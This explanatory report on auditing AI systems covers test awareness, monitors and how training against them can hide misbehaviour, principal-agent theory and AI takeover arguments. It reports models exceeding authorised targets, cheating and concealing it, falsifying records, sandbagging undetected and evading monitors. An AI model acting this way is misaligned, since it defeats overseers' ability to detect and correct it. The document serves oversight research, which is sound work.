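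Ordinary work gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic. To find out whether a model would take such a chance, an auditor usually has to invent one, and the model may recognize the invented situation as a test. A convincing test may also need working tools and an internet connection, which would let the model do more harm if it escaped the test environment.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This large improvement may well reflect better behaviour, but Astra's greater awareness of being tested could also explain it. Astra's system card acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

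Realistic tests can also lose their value over time. When a developer catches misbehaviour in deployment, turns it into a test and improves the model until it passes, the developer may be selecting for models that recognise oversight. This is another reason to keep some tests private.

### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, researchers can detect when a model is aware of being tested, suppress the internal patterns that accompany that awareness, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its original score was probably due in part to recognising the test.

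Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse when deployed than it was in tests.

Alternatively, asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case suppressing the thought would also make it worse at spotting real criminals. The method also reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness, so the second run was not a clean comparison.

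The internal signal is itself a proxy. In the figures for Mythos Preview, ambiguous turns outnumbered clear cases, so the overall rate depends heavily on how researchers classify the ambiguous ones. Few outside auditors have the deep access needed to repeat such work. For now, the method is better at casting doubt on a good test result than at confirming one.

### Comparing tests with use

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by examining how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates come from different models and can't be compared with each other, but both are far lower than the rates in alignment tests.

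If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of conversations, an auditor would have to examine about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. People cannot read that many, so auditors have to rely on an automated monitor to select which conversations they read, and they will not see any examples it misses.

Models may also reason about the monitor. OpenAI's researchers point out that a model that behaves well only because it believes someone is watching could misbehave whenever it believes nobody is. A private deployment that keeps few records might give a model that impression, and an auditor would also find the least evidence there.

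Training a model against a monitor can make its misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times a month, 90 times openly and 10 times covertly, and the monitor catches 90% of the open cases and 10% of the covert ones. It raises 82 flags. The developer then trains the model until most of the flags disappear. If the model now misbehaves openly 10 times and covertly 90 times, the monitor raises 18 flags, and the developer sees a fall of almost four-fifths even though the model still misbehaves 100 times a month.

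In a test that tempts OpenAI's o3 to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the training stretch that the researchers studied and the model's release. Metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI cannot yet rule out the second explanation and says it is working on ways to tell the difference.

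The same doubt applies to Astra's lower number of flags. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it was able to underperform on tests without being detected. If the monitors in the simulation relied on written reasoning, part of the drop in flags could be due to the monitors missing more misbehavior.

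METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. This suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Settling the question requires evidence from the developer's training records and internal use of the model, as well as from the finished model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. They can do this only if the developer keeps full records and shares them. The auditor should then find out which tests and monitors the developer used in training, either directly or to decide what to fix, and give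 the most weight to results from the others.

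## How learned systems differ from human agencies

An English hospital that cancels follow-up appointments to meet a target and a coding model that edits its own tests both raise a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. If a model is another imperfect agent, overseers can borrow what economists and lawyers have learned about managing people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this view to systems in which one AI model gives subtasks to others and combines their answers. The supervising model doesn't have all the information the others have, and if their goals differ from its own, the system may not do what was intended. Rauba and colleagues call this gap agency loss.

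That describes the problem well, but remedies designed for people may still fail on models. The best-known dispute about how far the comparison holds began with a 2019 blog post.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover, because machine learning is so good at achieving goals that people can measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help him work out whether he should vote for her that way, because the answer depends on what kind of society would result and whether he would want it. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

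Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people would notice and improve the measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated, and they would hand it to systems that also pursue measurable goals. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

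The second part of the post is about systems that seek influence, which would have a good reason to do well on any test. A developer that kept only models that seemed safe might therefore select for the ability to seem safe. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. In the comments he wrote that, in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

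He returned to the subject in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he compared future AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated that much work, they would have nobody else to do it, and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on agents. An "agency rent" is the extra amount an agent earns because the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work agents do.

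Suppose a business produces $100 of value and its owner loses $10 of that to imperfect agents, which leaves $90. If better agents raise the total to $1,000 and the losses grow in proportion, the owner keeps $900. The owner would be worse off than before only if the better agents wasted or took more than $910 of the $1,000.

Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but he does not include greater intelligence. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and they still tend to find modest losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to make the case for it.

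Parts of Hanson's own list apply to AI, with conflicting implications. Copies of one model may coordinate easily, which would make them harder to manage. Agents also have more power over a principal when they are hard to replace, but a developer can replace one copy with another in seconds.

In 1483 Richard, the uncle and protector of England's twelve-year-old king, Edward V, took the throne for himself. Adult kings also lost their thrones, so a fair test would compare how often this happened to child and adult kings. But the case illustrates a kind of loss that economists usually leave out of their models, in which the agent stops serving the principal and takes over.

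### What the economic models leave out

Christiano later explained that his argument does not need unusually large agency rents. He thinks people could become richer in absolute terms and still lose influence. If an economy grew from 100 to 1,000 and AI systems controlled 70% of it, people would have three times as much as before but less than a third of the total. Agency theory measures what an agent costs while it does its job, so it can miss the power the agent accumulates. For example, a steward who skims 5% a year costs his employer little at first but could eventually save enough to hire an army.

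Most economic models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take but cannot see which one it takes. A developer may not know that its coding model can find the expected answer in hidden source code, and so may reward the model for doing it. Economists can model this situation, but they have to assume from the start that the harmful action exists and that the principal doesn't know about it, so they cannot use the model to estimate how likely either is.

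Economists have rarely studied principals who reason less well than their agents. They also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, but legal enforcement would be little help against a system that courts could not control. Small changes in the assumptions can change the results, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to software.

Hanson has replied that critics could make this sort of complaint about any theory, and that ordinary employers face plenty of surprises too. He is right that intelligence alone does not make losses grow without limit, and those who expect something worse should explain what would cause it. But the absence of dangerous cases from the literature is weak evidence of safety if economists had little reason to study them.

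Experiments could eventually be more informative than either side's general argument. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), described in a comment under Hanson's post, gave language models a simple online shopping task. Agents built on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adapted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, so the newer model behaved less like the agent in an economics textbook. Both models are long out of date, and one shopping task cannot support a general rule.

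### Firms, public agencies and models

An auditor needs to know which restraints on human organisations are missing from a model, but doesn't have to settle this dispute.

| | Company | Public agency | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Profit, and managers' own careers | Legal duties, budgets and officials' careers | Whatever tendencies training produced, which may not include anything like a motive |
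| Pay and punishment | Responds to both | Officials respond; a fine mostly moves public money around | Has no wage or savings to lose |
| Shared norms | Staff learn them at home, at school and at work | The same, often with a professional code | Learned from text and feedback; may fail in unfamiliar situations |
| Search for loopholes | Limited by staff time and fear of discovery | Similar limits, often with tighter procedures | Training can include millions of attempts |
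| Speed | Often weeks or months to change a practice | Often months or years | Can take many actions in a minute |
| Identical copies | None; branches and staff differ | None; offices and staff differ | As many as the available computers can run |
| Dissent from within | Staff can object, resign or tell a journalist | The same, often with some legal protection | Copies tend to share the same faults, though a different model may report them |

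Breadth of search is the difference that matters most for proxy metrics. Suppose a scoring program has a loophole that one attempt in 100,000 would find by chance. Employees who together made 1,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a training run with a million attempts would almost certainly find it. People don't search at random, so a clever employee might spot the loophole sooner. But that employee might decide not to use it, out of conscience or fear, whereas training automatically reinforces its use.

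Copying a model changes the pattern of failures even when the average number stays the same. Suppose 1,000 human advisers each have an independent 1% chance of being willing to explain how to make a particular poison. On average ten would be willing, and 100 would be very unlikely. If a model has a 1% chance of the same fault and is copied 1,000 times, the average is still ten, but either all of the copies have the fault or none do. The developer can also repair every copy at once, which no employer can do with staff.

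Organisations that cheat usually need several people to keep quiet, and an auditor may find one who will talk. When training produces a model that games a test, there may be nobody who can tell the auditor, because no one at the company decided to cheat or knows that it happened.

### What makes a model easier to check

In other ways a model is much easier to examine than a company. Unlike an inspector questioning a hospital manager, an auditor can ask copies of a model the same question 5,000 times and expect 5,000 honest attempts at an answer. Each copy starts from the same state, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

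Auditors can run controlled experiments on an AI system because they can test it repeatedly without earlier tests affecting later ones. Suppose an auditor suspects that an AI assistant is more careful when a request mentions a safety review. The auditor sends it 5,000 dangerous requests with the mention and the same 5,000 without it. If the assistant answers two in the first set and 25 in the second, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the mention is the only thing that changed. At a company, the first inspection would affect how staff behaved during the second.

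An auditor can put a copy of an AI system in situations that would be unethical or too dangerous to arrange for people, such as a fake emergency in which breaking a rule appears to save lives. If the developer has kept earlier versions, the auditor can run the same test on them to find out roughly when a fault appeared. With white-box access, the auditor can also look inside the model for signs of what it has recognised.

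These advantages depend on the developer's cooperation and are greatest for a model on its own. An agent that browses the web or works with other agents may encounter different pages and messages on each run. The auditor can record and replay them, but the replay stops working once the agent does something new, because the recording contains no response to that action.

### Retraining on an audit's findings

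The developer can also retrain a model to correct the failures an auditor finds. Suppose the auditor finds 40 dangerous requests that the assistant answers, most of them about poisons, and gives them to the developer. The developer trains the assistant until it refuses all 40, and the auditor retests it and finds no failures.

Several different changes in the model could explain this result, and the retest cannot show which occurred. The assistant might now refuse to help anyone make a poison, as intended. It might refuse only requests worded like the auditor's, or every question that mentions chemicals, including harmless ones. Or it might have become better at recognising an audit.

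A developer that retrains a model after a bad audit may wrongly believe that it has fixed the fault. A company can also respond to a bad audit with a cosmetic change, but somebody there usually knows that the change is cosmetic.

The auditor can reduce this problem by disclosing a random half of its findings and keeping the rest for the retest. If the assistant refuses all 20 disclosed requests but answers 12 of the 20 withheld ones, the developer has mostly fixed the disclosed examples rather than the underlying fault. If it refuses all 20 withheld requests, the result is encouraging, but with so small a sample the failure rate on requests of this kind could still be as high as 14%.

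The auditor wrote both the withheld and the disclosed requests, so an assistant that recognises the auditor's style could pass both sets. The auditor should therefore add dangerous requests taken from real use. It should also add harmless questions about the same subjects, to check that the assistant has not simply started refusing too much.

Withholding findings also leaves users exposed to weaknesses the developer could have fixed. The auditor should disclose the remaining requests right after the retest. If one of them produces usable instructions for a nerve agent, the auditor should tell the developer immediately and write new tests later, even though this makes the retest harder.

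Finding out why the fault arose also helps. Perhaps the people who rated answers during training marked down refusals, and the assistant learned to answer too readily. Training it on 40 examples would leave that cause in place, so the next version might well have the same fault. The developer would have to correct the ratings and retrain the model on them. That costs more, but it gives the auditor a better reason to expect the repair to last.

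### Filling the gaps in instructions

Human agents also receive incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) discusses a robot that learns to carry boxes across a room. If its designers rewarded it only for delivering boxes, it may knock over a vase that later appears in its path. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk round the vase, even if their contract didn't mention it.

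Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what to do in every situation, and nearly all contracts are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts between people work anyway because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. They want AI researchers to build systems that can use the same outside rules.

Today's language models have made some progress on this, since they learn a great deal about human norms from text, and most would probably avoid the vase. But a model can describe a norm correctly and still not follow it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes used strategies that the task had explicitly forbidden. Because the instructions were explicit, better knowledge of human norms would not have solved the problem.

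In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which customers the agent may target or how it may advertise. Under American common law, a human agent has to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes has to ask what the principal wants. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be less certain of their principal's goals, so that they ask more often.

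Each question an agent asks takes up time the user hoped to save by delegating. An agent that makes 500 decisions a day sends the user ten questions if it asks about 2% of them and 100 if it asks about 20%, at which point the user may start approving them without reading. An auditor could give the agent deliberately vague instructions, some harmless and some risky, and check whether it asks mainly about the risky ones.

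### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt divides the traditional ways of controlling agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds problems with all three when the agent is an AI system.

A company can give its chief executive shares so that she gains when the owners do. This doesn't work on a model that has no use for money. Designers could perhaps build an AI agent that cared about its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

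A reward in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas a bonus gives an employee a reason to act that she can decide isn't good enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about neglect of unmeasured tasks still applies, but their remedy of a fixed wage doesn't carry over so easily. A model with no reward for a task will do whatever its earlier training inclined it to do, which may be excellent or useless.

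Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, a customer service agent may misstate a company's refund policy because it has never encountered a similar case, and no incentive would fix that. But the cheating that METR found shows that lack of skill is only part of the problem. Rerunning a task with the loophole closed can show whether the model lacked the skill.

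Monitoring applies better to AI agents, though people can do little of it themselves. If an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 100, she sees 1% of its work. Kolt also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who argue that it is odd to rely on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. He considers monitoring by other AI agents promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways and may encourage people to trust the system too much.

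Human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals about important facts. This duty is hard to apply to a model, because researchers cannot reliably establish what information a model has or whether its statements about that information are accurate. An auditor can ask a model to explain its behaviour and may get a useful lead, but should check the explanation against other evidence.

Of the methods used to oversee human agents, enforcement is the least suited to AI systems. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or damage his reputation, and these threats encourage him to behave. The threat of a fine or a prison sentence does not deter a model that values neither money nor freedom. Kolt argues that teaching a model to value its freedom would be a mistake, because it might then resist being switched off. The owner can still withdraw the model, unless the business has come to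 depend on it too heavily. The owner can also remove its access to payments or customer records. These steps prevent harm directly, so they work whether or not the model responds to threats.

### Fines and lawsuits against the developer

The company that builds a model is still made up of people with money, careers and reputations to protect. A regulator can fine it and an injured person can sue it. Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their models accordingly. A penalty can therefore influence a model, but only through the developer's response.

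Suppose an AI assistant helps someone make a poison, and a court orders its developer to pay $20 million. The developer has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing another case. If it knows how to fix the fault, the penalty should work much as it would for the maker of a faulty toaster. If it doesn't, it can only add safeguards or withdraw the product. The developer may also train the assistant harder on whatever test the court or regulator uses, so the penalty should depend as far as possible on how the assistant behaves in use.

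When an AI system causes harm, it can be unclear which company should pay. The developer supplied the model, but a business customer may have run it without the filter, and a user may have given it a reckless instruction. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses such problems as questions about who delegated what to whom. A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The customer would be responsible for switching off the filter, provided the developer had warned it of the danger. Auditors can help by recording who could change each setting.

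When a model seems disloyal to its user, the disloyalty sometimes comes from the company that developed it. An AI shopping assistant that steers people towards its developer's own products may be doing what the developer trained it to do. Kolt points out that private companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not, by default, give users the loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. In such cases, the auditor should look for a conflict of interest at the company, and consumer law may already provide a remedy.

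### Models as auditors

Auditors already use AI to read logs and score answers. A model can apply the same instructions to a million conversations and has no career that depends on pleasing the client, but its judgement can still be biased.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. When they used models to judge other models' answers, the judges favoured models similar to themselves. Earlier researchers had found that models prefer their own answers. Goel and colleagues showed that an auditor can't solve this problem just by using a different model as the judge if the two models make similar mistakes.

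Such a bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant A gives dangerous answers to 2 in 1,000 requests and assistant B to 1.5 in 1,000. The judge is similar to A and misses half of A's dangerous answers but only a tenth of B's. The measured rates are then 1 in 1,000 for A and 1.35 in 1,000 for B, so A looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Later in 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, reported the same tendency in a study of over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, and models that make the same mistakes on exam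 questions may not both fail to notice sabotage. Still, both results give auditors reason to doubt that a second model is an independent check.

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action 1% of the time. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one missed, that rises to 5%, so 50 of every 1,000 dangerous actions would get past both monitors instead of 10.

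Only a few companies make models good enough for this work, so an auditor may have to use a model made by the auditee or one of its competitors. The auditee's model is the worst choice, because it probably shares the faults of the system under test and the auditee could influence how it judges. If security rules allow no other model, the audit report should disclose this.

Auditors also need to measure how often their AI judge misses dangerous answers. Rereading a random sample of the answers it approved is slow because dangerous answers are rare. If 1 in 1,000 approved answers is dangerous, a person who rereads 500 has only about a 39% chance of finding even one. A quicker method is to add 200 answers that people have already confirmed as dangerous to the set the judge reviews. If the judge catches 160 of them, it misses about 20%, with a plausible range of 15% to 26%. The added answers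 should come from the system under test, since the judge may miss more dangerous answers from that system than from others.

An auditor can also give the same logs to models from two companies and have people read every case on which the models disagree. This misses mistakes that both models make, so people should also read some of the cases on which the models agree.
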